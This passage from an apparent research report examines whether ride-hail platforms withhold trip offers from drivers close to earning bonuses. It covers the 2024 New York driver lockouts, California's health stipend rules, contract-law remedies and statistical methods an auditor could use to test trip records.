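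The company has a clear business reason for this. Suppose it has too few drivers at night and too many in the morning. It could pay a bonus for night work, or it could promise night drivers the first requests in the morning. The promise requires no bonus money, because it rewards night drivers by making the other morning drivers wait longer.

Passengers benefit too, since more drivers are available at times when drivers are scarce. Using a model of the market, Chen and colleagues estimate that ending the preference would at first cut the company's revenue by 12% and the combined gains of passengers, drivers and the company by 7%. If the company then raised fares in response, the combined loss would shrink to 1.4%. Drivers who switched to a more flexible schedule would be 3.5% better off.

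Platform X's dispatch system uses a driver's record over several weeks to decide who waits, which makes blocking technically more plausible. However, a driver who is close to a large trip target has usually worked a lot, and on Platform X that driver would tend to get requests sooner. The company also wrote this rule deliberately and told drivers about it, so it is not an example of software learning a harmful strategy by itself.

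A preference like this could hide blocking. Suppose priority cuts a hard-working driver's average wait from 10 minutes to 9, and blocking near the bonus raises it back to 10. An auditor who compared that driver with less active ones would find the same average wait and might conclude that bonuses made no difference.

### What the records leave out

These studies show that at least one large platform has sent more requests to some drivers because of their work history. They also make it plausible that Uber's pay now depends partly on the driver, though Uber denies it. None of them examines what happens to a driver's requests as the driver gets closer to a bonus.

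*The Incentive Game Under Target Effects in Ridesharing* uses records from a leading platform to study how bonuses affect drivers' hours. Drivers aimed for a certain daily income, so a larger bonus did not always make them work longer. The paper estimates that a better bonus plan could have raised the platform's profit by $4.3 million a month. It does not examine how the dispatch software responds to drivers who are close to earning a bonus.

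Drivers' own habits can also resemble blocking in the records. *The Impact of Behavioral and Economic Drivers on Gig Economy Workers* finds that workers tend to work less when they reach an income goal. A driver who reaches the day's goal after 94 of the 96 trips needed for a bonus might take a long dinner break. In records that contain only completed trips, the break would look like a long wait for a request.

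Chicago publishes a large set of ride-hail trip records but removes the drivers' identities. Bonus progress is a count of one driver's trips, so nobody can calculate it from these data. *Uncovering Disparities in Rideshare Drivers Earning and Work Patterns* (2025) had to simulate which trips a single driver might have made in a day.

The table lists what each study reports about the information needed to test for blocking.

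| Study | Bonus terms or progress | Waiting time | Declined offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binns and colleagues, UK | Not reported | Yes | Acceptance rates |
| Calacci and colleagues, US | Raised by drivers, not measured | Not reported | Too laborious to collect |
| Sherman, US | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Kala, US | Not reported | Yes, between trips | Rejection rates |
| Chen and colleagues, Asia | Not reported | Yes | Cancellations only, for ten days |
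| *Uncovering Disparities*, Chicago | Cannot be calculated | Simulated workdays only | Not reported |
| *The Incentive Game*, leading platform | Bonus rates | Not reported | Not reported |

Acceptance and rejection rates only partly replace records of the offers themselves. A driver who declines half of all offers may decline none when one trip short of a bonus, so an auditor cannot tell from an overall rate whether the software sent that driver fewer requests or worse ones.

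Averages can also hide blocking. Suppose upfront pricing cuts a driver's usual wait from 10 minutes to 9, but blocking raises the wait to 20 minutes for the last five trips before a bonus. If the driver makes 96 trips a week, the average wait still falls, to about 9.6 minutes. Kala's finding that waits became shorter is therefore compatible with blocking. The UK finding that waits became longer is also compatible with blocking, but waits there could have grown for every driver regardless of bonuses.

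Payment records alone would not fill the gap either. The files that Uber gave the UK drivers include many kinds of payments, and bonuses they earned might be among them. But if a driver missed a bonus by one trip, there would be no payment to record, and a researcher would need the original offer to know that the driver had been trying for one.

The UK data set is probably large enough for a first test. If only 1% of its 1.5 million trips came just before a bonus, it would contain 15,000 relevant waits. If those waits were independent and averaged 10 minutes, the researchers could estimate the average to within about ten seconds, a margin far smaller than the slowdowns drivers describe. They would still have to allow for deadlines, quiet hours and crowding, but their main obstacle is that they have no record of which bonuses each driver was offered and when.

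Uber holds that record and the trip data, but the research it has commissioned, HR&Advisors' *Rideshare Driver Earnings Benchmarking Study* (2025), instead examines what drivers in Chicago, Philadelphia and Portland earn after their costs.

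## Has a platform been shown to defeat a pay rule?

In 2024, Uber and Lyft repeatedly locked New York City drivers out of their apps. This made drivers look busier in the data that the city used to set their minimum pay, which could keep that minimum down. Neither company denied the lockouts. This is the clearest documented example of ride-hail companies withholding work in a way that could reduce what they owed drivers, though it did not involve bonuses.

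### How New York sets minimum pay

The city's Taxi and Limousine Commission, which regulates taxis and ride-hail cars, has set a minimum for every Uber and Lyft trip since February 2019. The formula pays drivers for waiting indirectly, through the utilization rate, the share of drivers' working time that they spend carrying passengers:

minimum pay = (per-mile rate × miles + per-minute rate × minutes) / utilization rate

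Working time means all the time drivers are logged in, including time spent waiting and driving to pickups. In an example from the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Notice of Promulgation* (2025), drivers carry passengers for half of their working time, so a trip pays $40 instead of $20.

The NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Notice of Promulgation* (2023) gives the original rates of $0.631 a mile and $0.287 a minute. A trip of 7.5 miles and 30 minutes comes to $13.34, which is then divided by the utilization rate to get the minimum pay. The minimum is $23.00 at 58%, the rate the commission used from the start, and would be $25.17 at 53%. Raising the utilization rate from 53% to 58% therefore cuts the minimum by 1 − 53/58, or 8.6%.

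In 2023 the commission added a threshold. If the measured rate for the whole industry was at least 53% over a calendar year, the formula would keep using 58% the next year. Otherwise, it would use the measured rate starting in March. A measured rate of 52.9% instead of 53% would raise minimum pay by 9.6%. As with a threshold bonus, a small difference at the deadline could decide a large payment, but here the companies saved money by reaching the target.

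The industry's rate was 53.3% in the 12 months through April 2024, just before the lockouts. If drivers had spent a little over 1% more time waiting or driving to pickups, the rate would have dropped below 53%.

Logging drivers out removes their waiting time from the record. Suppose drivers are logged in for 100 hours and carry passengers for 52 of them, a utilization rate of 52%. If the app logs idle drivers out for two of the other 48 hours, the recorded rate rises to 53.1% (52 of 98 hours). The drivers may spend those two hours parked in the same place, still hoping for a trip, but the formula now uses 58% instead of 52%, which lowers the next year's minimum by about 10%.

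Uber and Lyft had already restricted access in 2019, and in 2023 the commission lowered the threshold from a proposed 56% to 53% to reduce the incentive for lockouts.

### What Bloomberg found

Uber began locking drivers out in May 2024, according to Bloomberg News' *Uber is locking out NYC drivers mid-shift to lower minimum pay* (2024). Some lockouts lasted more than an hour. One full-time driver, who was locked out four or five times a day, said ten hours of work now brought in barely $170, down from $300 to $350. Uber said it locked drivers out when demand fell too far below supply. In June, Lyft told its drivers it would soon have to do the same.

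The companies later said that lockouts were rare, according to Online Journalism Awards' *Crowdsourcing Rideshare Driver Lockouts*, so Bloomberg set out to count them. GIJN's *Using WhatsApp to Crowdsource Data on Ride Hailing Companies’ Labor Lockouts*, by the Bloomberg journalist Leon Yin, describes how reporters built a WhatsApp tipline where drivers could send screenshots of their locked apps. In three weeks from mid-August, nearly 900 drivers, about 1% of those registered in the city, sent more than 7,300 screenshots. Reporters checked the company and time on each one and discarded any they couldn't confirm. They also heard from 119 drivers willing to be interviewed.

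The screenshots showed lockouts at practically every hour of every day. Uber locked drivers out 109 times during periods when it had guaranteed them access. Bloomberg also collected prices at 83 addresses every ten minutes and found more than 430 lockouts near surge zones, where demand exceeds the supply of drivers and prices rise.

Drivers who send screenshots to reporters are not a random sample, so these figures can't show what share of drivers lost access or for how long. The screenshots are much stronger evidence of timing, because a single verified image can show that a lockout happened at a given hour. The lockouts near surge zones are hard to reconcile with Uber's explanation that demand was low. Surge prices rose after nearly half of these lockouts, but that could easily be a coincidence, so it is less clear that the lockouts pushed prices up.

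Bloomberg also applied different utilization rates to six months of past trips and estimated that each company had withheld millions of dollars in pay. Brad Lander, then the city's comptroller, put drivers' losses at hundreds of millions of dollars and warned that they could exceed $1 billion a year (NYC Comptroller, *Comptroller Lander & Taxi Workers Alliance Demand an End*, 2024).

The larger figure, $1 billion, looks too high if the true utilization rate was near 53%. For an 8.6% cut to cost drivers that much, their minimum pay after the cut would have to total about $10.6 billion, or roughly $119,000 for each of the city's 89,000 or so active drivers. Drivers told Bloomberg they made up to $400 a shift before the lockouts. At that rate, a full-time driver working 250 shifts would make only $100,000.

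### The companies' defense

Uber and Lyft both blamed the pay rule for the lockouts. "We agree that lockouts are horrible," an Uber spokesperson told Bloomberg, adding that the alternative was to remove drivers from the app. Lyft said it used lockouts nowhere else. Each company also blamed the other, because the commission measured utilization across the industry. If Lyft's drivers sat idle, Uber could have to pay its own drivers more.

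The companies were right that the formula rewarded them for cutting idle time, as it was meant to. The commission had expected them to do this mainly by not signing up more drivers than they had trips for. It says they instead kept adding drivers for years, then restricted people who were already working a shift. Uber says it froze sign-ups in April 2023, largely because of the pay rule. A surplus of drivers would explain why the companies wanted fewer people on their apps, but not why they locked drivers out near surge zones.

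James Parrott and Michael Reich, the economists who evaluated the formula for the commission in 2018, predicted several other responses to the pay rule. They expected companies to consider drivers' records of working very long hours when allocating trips. Neither the commission nor Bloomberg reports finding that companies did this.

### How the city changed the rule

In July 2024, the mayor announced a deal under which Uber would end lockouts by Labor Day, Lyft would minimize them, and both would pause sign-ups. The day after Labor Day, drivers showed Khafagy screenshots of new lockouts (*Uber Still Locks Drivers Out Of The App Despite NYC Deal*, 2024). Uber said it had removed the restrictions, while the commission said it knew of reports that some drivers still couldn't log in. Yin says Uber's lockouts ended in early September and Lyft's ended later.

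The commission's chair, David Do, testified in March 2025 that the main purpose of the lockouts was to "artificially inflate the utilization rate," according to citymeetings.nyc's *Driver lockouts and proposed rule changes* (2025).

It is uncertain whether the lockouts changed what drivers were paid per trip. The NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Driver Pay Rates* lists a minimum of $1.414 a mile for March to July 2025. The formula was still using 58%, because taking the 2024 mileage rate of about $0.789, adding 3.92% for inflation and dividing by 0.58 gives $1.414. The companies therefore avoided the higher minimum for those five months. But the industry had been at 53.3% before the lockouts began, and it might have stayed above 53% without them.

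Under rules that took effect on August 1, 2025, the commission sets the utilization rate in advance, at 53.3% for the per-minute part of the formula and 68.5% for the per-mile part, which uses the share of miles that drivers travel with a passenger. The rates no longer change automatically when drivers spend more or less time waiting. This resembles the remedy of charging a dispatch optimizer a fixed estimate of the week's bonus cost, because the company's current actions no longer change what it owes. A weaker incentive remains, since the commission still monitors utilization and can change the rates through a new rule.

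Companies must also give drivers 72 hours' notice before restricting their access on a given day. Once a driver logs in, the company must keep the app open to that driver for 16 hours, except in cases such as misconduct or declining too many trips. Each violation carries a $500 fine. Companies must report why a driver became unavailable, and one of the listed reasons is "supply management."

Not every driver gained from the new formula. Compared with the rates just before August, the per-mile minimum fell by 12% and the per-minute minimum rose by 9%, so minimum pay fell for any trip averaging more than about 19 miles an hour. Drivers who depend on long trips objected in comments on the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Driver Minimum Pay Rule Amendment* (2025).

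Uber said in June 2025 that it did not expect further lockouts, according to TTNews' *NYC Sets Smaller Driver Pay Raise After Uber, Lyft Resistance*. NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Industry Notice #26-03* (2026) raised the August 2025 minimums by 3.36% for inflation, to $1.283 a mile and $0.681 a minute, so the fixed utilization rates still applied in March 2026. In November 2026 Mayor Zohran Mamdani nominated three worker advocates to the commission's board, subject to City Council approval. The head of the drivers' union said the commission couldn't use its power over the companies without a full board, according to NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Nominates Three Worker Advocates to Fight for Taxi Drivers* (2026).

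Lander accused Uber and Lyft of exploiting a loophole, which is different from underpaying drivers outright. Peterson (2026), in *New York protects gig workers. California does not*, reports a case of outright underpayment. In September 2026, the city announced a $131.5 million settlement with DoorDash over chronic underpayment and late payment of delivery workers.

### California's health stipend

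California has a pay rule that depends more directly on dispatch. Proposition 22, which voters approved in 2020, requires ride-hail and delivery companies to give a health insurance stipend to drivers who work enough hours. Drivers who average at least 25 hours of engaged time a week get the full stipend, and those who average at least 15 but less than 25 get half. Companies calculate the stipend every quarter, according to KFF Health News.

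Engaged time runs from when a driver accepts a trip to when they complete it, so waiting for an offer doesn't count. PolitiFact cites an estimate by California's Legislative Analyst's Office that drivers spend about a third of their time waiting. At that rate, a driver has to work 37.5 hours a week to reach 25 engaged hours. The Rideshare Guy points out that drivers can't combine hours from different companies. A driver who works 40 hours for one company has about 27 engaged hours and gets the full stipend, but one who splits those hours evenly between two companies has about 13 at each and gets nothing.

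A small change in dispatch could cost a driver half the stipend. If a driver works 37.5 hours a week and longer waits cut engaged time from 25 hours to 24, the driver drops below the upper threshold. A company that counted the stipend as a cost would have the same reason to pass over this driver as to pass over driver A, who is one trip short of a $100 bonus.

Little is known about how many drivers reach the thresholds. PolicyLink, a research and advocacy group, called on regulators to make companies report the share of drivers who receive the stipend. The Markup's *California Companies Wrote Their Own Gig Worker Law* (2024) found that no state agency was making sure workers got the pay and benefits voters had approved. No published study appears to have tested whether dispatch software steers drivers away from the thresholds.

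Drivers can also miss payments because of bad records. In The Rideshare Guy's *California Drivers Question Prop 22 Health Care Stipend*, a driver who logged his own hours found that Uber's totals were always wrong, usually too low but sometimes too high. Errors in both directions suggest faulty tracking rather than a plan to save money, although one driver's log is weak evidence.

### From lockouts to bonuses

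The New York case weakens the argument that a ride-hail company would never withhold work to reduce what it owes. But a company has less reason to do this with bonuses, because it sets them itself and can offer smaller ones the next week. In New York, the city imposed the pay formula, which applied to every trip for a year.

The companies also chose to use lockouts. Lyft announced its lockouts by email, and both companies defended the practice to reporters. Software may have chosen which drivers to lock out and when, but there is no evidence that an algorithm learned the tactic from data.

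The lockouts were also far easier to detect than blocking would be. A locked-out driver could photograph the message on the screen, but a driver passed over for the last trip needed for a bonus sees only an ordinary waiting screen, and pictures of that would prove nothing. Outsiders still needed company data to measure the lockouts' effect on pay. In his *Letter to Taxi and Limousine Commission on Utilization Rates* (2024), NYC Comptroller Lander asked for the raw trip records behind the utilization rate and the commission's messages with the companies.

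New York's new rules wouldn't prevent blocking either, because they guarantee drivers access to the app but not trip offers. A company could let a driver stay logged in for all 16 hours and still send the 96th trip to someone else.

### When a company prevents its own payment from falling due

A driver who could prove blocking might have a claim under ordinary contract law. A threshold bonus is a conditional promise, and under the prevention doctrine in US law, a party that wrongfully keeps a condition from being met cannot refuse to pay because it wasn't met.

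In *Patterson v. Meyerhofer* (1912), a man had agreed to sell a woman four houses that he planned to buy at auction. She went to the auction, outbid him and bought them for less than she had agreed to pay him. New York's highest court ruled against her, holding that each party to a contract implicitly promises not to "intentionally and purposely" stop the other from carrying it out. *Fortune v. National Cash Register* (1977) is closer to the case of a driver's bonus. A jury found that a company had fired a salesman in bad faith, and Massachusetts' highest court upheld the verdict for him even though his contract let the company dismiss him at any time. The court held that an employer could not use that power to avoid paying bonuses on a sale.

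Both cases involved deliberate acts, but proof of intent isn't always necessary. According to the commentary in the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of US law, the test is whether a party's breach "contributed materially" to the failure of the condition. A driver would have difficulty showing a breach, since platforms don't usually promise anyone a particular trip. The driver would probably have to rely on the duty of good faith implied in every contract under US law, and a company's motive often matters in deciding whether it violated that duty. Courts may also reject the claim if the contract permits the conduct or puts the risk of it on the driver.

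A written rule to save money by keeping drivers from earning bonuses would be strong evidence of bad faith. Bad faith is harder to show when the software learned the policy, because the company could say that nobody wanted or knew about the result. That defense would be much weaker if staff discovered the pattern and left the software running.

The driver's loss must also result from the breach. In the earlier example, halving the offer rate raised the share of drivers who miss the bonus from about 4% to 21%. About four of every 21 drivers who miss it would therefore have missed it anyway, and nobody can tell which four. Under the Restatement's commentary, the party in breach must show that the condition would have failed even without the breach, which would favor the drivers here.

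The doctrine would do little to help a driver like Domingo, who waited 45 minutes for his last trip but got it. He met the condition, so the company owed him only the $100 under the bonus contract. He would need a different claim to recover anything for the wait.

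## How could trip records separate blocking from noise?

An auditor with detailed trip records could test for blocking without seeing the dispatch software. If the software holds drivers back to save bonus money, a driver's offers should slow down near their bonus target and recover once they reach it. A quiet evening, by contrast, slows offers to all nearby drivers, however close they are to their targets. The tests below use standard statistical methods to look for this difference.

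### Modeling the offer rate

The auditor should count offers rather than completed trips, because drivers choose which offers to accept. A driver's offer rate is the number of offers divided by the minutes the driver spends online and free. Declined offers still count, since the software sent them.

Some waits end without an offer because the driver gives up. Suppose a driver who is close to earning a bonus waits ten times. Eight of the waits end in an offer after 10 minutes, and the other two end when the driver logs off after 40 minutes. If the auditor drops the two unfinished waits, the average wait is 10 minutes. But the driver got 8 offers in 160 minutes, or one every 20 minutes. Blocking would make drivers give up more often, so leaving out unfinished waits would hide the worst cases.

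Drivers also sometimes get their next offer before they finish the current trip, so they don't wait at all. Software could slow a driver down by withholding these early offers, so the auditor should compare how often drivers get them.

A simple model splits the offer rate into three factors:

offer rate = driver's usual rate × local rate at that hour × effect of trips remaining

A driver's usual rate comes from that driver's other waits. The local rate comes from other drivers waiting in the same neighborhood during the same hour of the same day, because one Sunday night can be much quieter than another. A standard regression for counts estimates all the factors together. If the factor for trips remaining is 0.83 for drivers who are one trip short of a bonus, they get 17% fewer offers per minute than expected and wait 20% longer.

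Suppose drivers usually wait 10 minutes for a trip. On Sunday night, those a few trips short of a bonus wait 20 minutes, twice as long as usual, while drivers with no bonus in the same places wait 16 minutes, or 1.6 times as long. The quiet night accounts for most of the increase, but drivers close to a bonus still wait 25% longer than the place and hour explain (2 / 1.6 = 1.25).

The driver's usual rate can drift during the week. On Platform X, the Asian company that gives priority to drivers with high scores, drivers earn about 0.3 points per order on average, according to Chen and colleagues. A driver who completes 96 orders therefore gains about 29 points, or 12% of the paper's example score of 236.6, although points more than thirty days old drop out at the same time. If a platform uses such a score, the model should include it.

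It should also include recent refusals. Chen and colleagues cite news reports that a DoorDash courier who declines a long delivery may stop getting requests. A UK driver who met Binns and colleagues wondered whether he was getting no dispatches because he had "just rejected two." If drivers become choosier near a bonus and the software penalizes refusals, their offers will slow down even if the software doesn't take the bonus into account.

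The most useful comparison is between drivers who have completed the same number of trips but have different bonus targets. Two drivers with 95 trips have probably worked similar hours and may be equally tired. If one needs 96 trips and the other needs 120, the platform is close to having to pay a bonus only to the first.

This comparison can miss blocking by software that isn't given the targets. Suppose most drivers in a city need 96 trips, and the software has learned from weekly trip counts that drivers with about 95 tend to become expensive. It might slow down both drivers in the comparison, and the auditor would find no difference between them. A second comparison, with nearby drivers who have completed far fewer trips, would show the slowdown.

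Both comparisons can exaggerate how much a blocked driver loses, because the trips go to other drivers. Suppose ten drivers near a bonus and ten other drivers share 20 requests in an hour. Without blocking, each group gets ten. If the software moves two requests from the first group to the second, the drivers near a bonus get eight and the others get twelve. The first group then gets a third fewer requests than the second, but blocking has reduced its requests by only a fifth. If the software moves no requests, this exaggeration doesn't occur, so it doesn't cause false alarms.

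The number of trips remaining is only a rough guide to the platform's incentive to block a driver. An auditor can get a better measure by estimating the chance that the next trip decides whether the driver earns the bonus, then multiplying it by the size of the bonus. If the software is saving bonus money, offers should slow down most where this figure is highest, and a $160 bonus should slow them more than a $10 one.

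Finally, the auditor should run the same model on the pay and pickup distance of each offer, because blocking through the pricing optimizer would make the offers worse without changing their number.

### Before and after the target

Once a driver completes the 96th trip, the platform owes the bonus and can no longer avoid paying it by withholding work. It also gains nothing more from keeping the driver working toward the target. If blocking caused the slowdown, the slowdown should end there. An auditor can compare a driver's last three waits before the target with the first three after it, which often fall on the same evening in the same part of town. Other drivers' waits over the same period show how much demand changed.

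The main difficulty is that many drivers go home once they have the bonus. Suppose half of all drivers reach the target on busy nights, when waits average 5 minutes, and half on slow nights, when waits average 15. The average wait before the target is 10 minutes. If every driver keeps working on busy nights but only a third do on slow ones, the average after the target is 7.5 minutes. Waits seem to have dropped by 25%, although the software did not change.

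The auditor can avoid this by using only drivers who kept working, whose waits in this example average 7.5 minutes both before and after. But if drivers tend to go home after a long final wait, those who stay will mostly be the ones whose final wait was short. Their later waits will look long by comparison, which could hide blocking.

Drivers who reach the target in the middle of a shift are the best cases to study, because few of them log off then. Those who stay may still be unusual. *The Incentive Game Under Target Effects in Ridesharing* found that drivers work toward a daily income, so a driver who is still online may have earned less than usual that day.

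The platform often has the least reason to deny the bonus in the cleanest cases. A driver who reaches the target on Friday afternoon, with two days left, was going to earn it anyway. The auditor should therefore report early and late cases separately. A slowdown that appears only near the deadline would suggest that the platform is trying to deny bonuses, while one that also appears with days to spare would suggest that it is trying to delay drivers.

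Some offers have more than one target. If a driver gets $50 at 60 trips and another $60 at 80, the incentive to block drops sharply after the 60th trip, because the 61st will rarely determine whether the driver reaches 80. The incentive then grows again as the driver nears 80. If the algorithm were blocking drivers, waits would lengthen before each target and shorten after it.

Other bonuses need a different cutoff. On the Thai food-delivery platform that Sinchaisri studied, some riders earn a bonus by completing enough orders each day for part of a week. A rider who finishes today's orders can still earn the bonus later, so the platform can still have an incentive to block that rider the next day. Uber's Service Fee Quest could reverse the expected pattern, because Uber's fee drops when a driver reaches the target and an algorithm that optimizes for profit might then send more trips to other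 drivers.

### False targets

An auditor who finds a slowdown near the real target should check that the same method doesn't also show one at a trip count that earns no bonus. The simplest check is to pretend that a driver's target was 70 trips instead of 96 and compare waits just before and after the 70th trip. If waits seem to shorten there too, the method is probably measuring something other than blocking.

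Drivers usually reach a false target of 70 earlier in the week, so this check can't detect errors caused by the deadline. To detect those, the auditor can swap targets among drivers in the same city and week who have similar trip counts. Suppose only 10 of 999 random swaps produce a drop in waits at least as large as the real one. If the targets made no difference, the real drop would rank that high about 11 times in 1,000.

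An auditor could also compare trip bonuses with bonuses for time spent online. A platform can't easily keep a driver from earning an online-time bonus by withholding trips, because waiting counts toward the target. If offers slow down near trip targets but not near online-time targets, driver fatigue or the time of the week becomes a less likely explanation.

The Thai platform has already run an experiment suited to this test. Sinchaisri describes how, over two months, 30 regions each switched from week to week between bonuses for orders and bonuses for hours. Some riders had daily targets and others had longer ones, and one condition had no added bonus. Sinchaisri used the results to estimate how many hours each bonus added and what those hours cost. An auditor could use the same records to check whether riders who were one order short of a bonus got fewer offers than riders with the same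 order counts in weeks without an order bonus.

### Weekly trip counts

An auditor without records of offers could still count the trips each driver completes each week. If bonuses made no difference, the numbers of drivers who finish with 94, 95, 96 and 97 trips should form a smooth curve. A density test checks for a sudden jump or drop at the target. A bunching test also estimates how many drivers' totals shifted. It fits a smooth curve to the counts well away from the target and compares that curve with the actual counts near the target.

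Three economists used a jump of this kind to detect US employers avoiding overtime pay. Federal law lets a company withhold overtime from managers whose salary is above a threshold, which was $455 a week in the period studied. If companies give employees manager titles to avoid paying overtime, the share of employees with those titles should jump just above that salary.

Cohen, Gurun and Ozel (2023) report this pattern in *Too Many Managers*. Manager titles became almost five times as common just above the threshold, according to the abstract. The study used job postings from 2010 to 2018, according to CBS News' *Companies save billions of dollars by giving employees fake "manager" titles*. Some jobs had titles such as "Director of First Impressions" for the same work as a front desk clerk's.

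A jump alone could have had an innocent cause, such as employers preferring a round salary for junior managers. Cohen and colleagues looked at cases where the overtime rule gave companies no reason to change titles. They found no similar jump at other salaries, or in five states that had their own overtime rules. The same companies also showed no jump for hourly workers, whose overtime pay doesn't depend on their title. An innocent explanation would have to fit all three results.

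Companies that used such titles heavily were also more likely to face Department of Labor enforcement later. This suggests that the measure identifies companies that break overtime rules, though it doesn't prove that any particular title was a sham. The threshold rose to $684 a week in 2020, according to Fortune (2023). A jump caused by the rule should move with the threshold, so a change like this allows another check. Drivers' bonus targets change every week, so an auditor could repeat this check many times.

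Trip counts are harder to interpret than job titles because they depend on both the driver and the platform, whereas an employer alone decides what a posting says. Sinchaisri reviews research showing that people work harder as they approach a reward and often finish just past the threshold. This extra effort moves drivers from just below the bonus target to just above it, while blocking keeps some of them below.

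Suppose that without a bonus, 200 drivers would finish a week with 91 to 95 trips and another 200 with 96 to 100. The bonus leads 120 drivers in the lower group to try to reach the 96-trip target, but blocking stops 40 of them. The records then show 120 drivers below the target and 280 who reached it. They would show the same numbers if only 80 drivers had tried and the software had blocked nobody. An auditor who sees a surplus above the target therefore can't rule out blocking.

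Drivers can also reach the target by cheating. TechCabal, a news site that covers technology in Africa, describes drivers who accept a fake short trip and end it after a kilometer, and the trip still counts toward the bonus. These fake trips add to the surplus above the target and make the effect of blocking even harder to see.

Trip counts are more informative when the auditor also knows what each driver was doing before the deadline. A driver who finished with 95 trips and logged off at six in the evening probably chose to stop, but one who finished with 95 after waiting online for the last 50 minutes did not. If waits like the second driver's are more common among drivers with a bonus at stake than among nearby drivers with the same count and a different target, blocking becomes a more likely explanation.

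### How many waits are enough?

Suppose an auditor compares two equal groups of waits, one near the target and one from similar drivers who are not near a target. The usual standard is a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no real difference, and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the size that matters. If waits follow an exponential distribution, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln R)²

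waits, where R is the ratio of the two average waits, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% and 0.84 to the 80%. For a wait that is 20% longer, ln R is 0.182 and n is about 470. The last column of the table assumes that one driver has three waits near a bonus each week.

| Increase in the average wait | Waits needed in each group | Time one driver would need |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 33 | 11 weeks |
| 50% | 95 | 32 weeks |
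| 20% | 470 | 3 years |
| 10% | 1,730 | 11 years |
| 5% | 6,600 | 42 years |

A driver who keeps a careful log could therefore notice within a few months if waits near a bonus were twice as long as others. But the driver couldn't tell from the log whether the hour, the crowd or the software was responsible. One driver's records are nearly useless for detecting a smaller slowdown, but 1,000 drivers could collect 6,600 waits in just over two weeks.

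These numbers are too low for real data. Waits from an even mix of busy and slow nights, as in the example above, vary more than the formula assumes. The auditor would need about 700 waits per group instead of 470, unless the model accounts for whether each night was busy or slow.

Waits on the same evening also tend to be long or short together. A common correction multiplies the sample size by

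1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of waits from each evening in a city and ρ is the correlation between them. With 50 waits per evening and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 3.45. Each group then needs about 1,600 waits to detect a 20% increase and about 23,000 to detect a 5% increase. At that correlation, even a million waits from one evening would be worth no more than 20 independent ones, so the auditor should add evenings and cities rather than more drivers on the same night. Comparing drivers at the same place and hour removes some of this shared variation, which makes the penalty smaller.

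Comparing several cities also helps rule out local accidents, such as a canceled concert or a closed bridge, because a companywide policy should appear in most of them. But if the auditor tests 20 cities separately at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Testing each city at the 0.25% level lowers that chance to about 5%, but the auditor then needs about 900 waits per group in each city to detect a 20% increase, up from 470, before any correction for clustering.

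Auditors can also produce false alarms by trying many versions of a test. If an auditor tests the last trip, the last three, the last five and the last ten, each at the 5% level, and then reports the largest slowdown, the chance of a false alarm is more than 5%. The auditor can prevent this by preregistering the study, which means publishing the main test, the cities and the rules for excluding data before looking at the results.

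With a company's full records, chance is no longer the main problem. The Lyft study by Li and colleagues covers more than 47 million rides. If 1% of them followed a wait near a bonus, an auditor could detect a slowdown of about 1%, even after multiplying the required sample size by 3.45. On a ten-minute wait, that is six seconds. Drivers could cause a slowdown that small by parking in slightly worse spots when they are near a bonus, so the plan should also state how large a slowdown has to be to matter. An auditor could also use a sample this large to help clear a company, by showing that any difference is far smaller than drivers describe.

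### What ordinary causes would look like

The table shows what an auditor should expect from blocking and from the ordinary explanations for slow trips near a bonus. "Nearby drivers" means drivers waiting in the same place at the same hour who are not close to a target.

| Cause | Offer rate just before the target | Just after the target | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking to save bonus money | Lower than for nearby drivers | Recovers | Larger slowdown for larger bonuses |
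| Random long waits or selective memory | Same as nearby drivers | No change | Long waits equally common at other trip counts |
| Quiet hours before the deadline | Low for everyone | Stays low | Drivers without bonuses wait just as long |
| Crowding | Low for everyone | Recovers for everyone as drivers go home | More free drivers per request |
| Choosier drivers | Same as nearby drivers | No change | More declined offers before the target |
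| Drivers who accept everything | Same as others in the same spot | No change | More waits in quiet areas |
| Breaks after reaching an income goal | Same for each minute online | No change | Longer gaps between trips, with time offline |
| Targets near a driver's usual output | Same as nearby drivers | No change | Many weeks end close to the target |
| A rule favoring drivers with fewer trips | Lower than for nearby drivers | Stays low | Also affects drivers without bonuses |

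The last row is the hardest to separate from blocking. A company might reasonably share out work by giving the next request to the driver with the fewest trips that week. Drivers near a large target would wait longer, but so would drivers with the same number of trips and no bonus.

Software that has learned to use weekly trips as a proxy for bonus progress would also slow down both groups. An auditor could distinguish it from a sharing rule by looking at drivers who have passed the most common target. Under the sharing rule, a driver with 105 trips should wait even longer than one with 95. If the software has instead learned that drivers are expensive just before 96 trips, offers should recover once a driver is well past that number.

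Another effect can also hide blocking. If drivers near a bonus accept almost every offer, software that favors reliable drivers might send them more offers, which could offset a slowdown caused by blocking. Finding no difference in waiting times would then show that these drivers don't wait longer overall, but it wouldn't rule out that their progress toward the bonus affects the offers they get.

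### Which records, and who can get them?

An auditor needs each bonus offer's target, reward, start, deadline and any other conditions. Some bonuses require a quality score of at least 70, according to TechCabal, and rejecting trips can lower that score. The auditor also needs the times when each driver logged on and off, the driver's approximate location while waiting, and the time, pay, pickup distance and outcome of every trip offer. Records of completed trips and bonus payments show how far the driver had progressed toward each bonus and whether the company paid it.

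In the UK and the EU, drivers can ask a company for the data it holds about them. Binns and colleagues usually received 40 to 45 files for each Uber driver, including records of payments and waiting time. The files had no number identifying each trip, so the researchers had to match payments to trips by their times. In February 2022 the field that had shown the passenger's fare began to show something else, which left a year-long gap in the data on Uber's share. An auditor would have to check that the fields for waiting time and offers kept the same meaning throughout.

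Worker Info Exchange often had to complain to regulators or involve lawyers before platforms responded to requests for the files. Relying on volunteers is less of a problem when comparing each driver's waits before and after a target than in a survey, but the result might still not apply to all drivers.

The missing bonus terms may be the easiest gap to fill. Taking a screenshot of every trip offer was impractical for the union members who worked with Calacci and colleagues, but a bonus offer stays in the app for days. A driver could take one screenshot a week while parked and later request the trip data. If 200 drivers did this and each had three waits before reaching a target and three after it every week, they would collect 600 waits of each kind per week. Even with the correction for clustering, about three weeks of data would be enough to detect a 20% slowdown, and about nine months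 would be enough to detect a 5% slowdown.

A pool of 200 drivers in a large city would rarely include two who were free in the same neighborhood at the same hour, so it would suit the before-and-after test better than the comparison with nearby drivers. US drivers can pool their records through tools such as FairFare, which collects past trips and pay but not the offers a driver declined.

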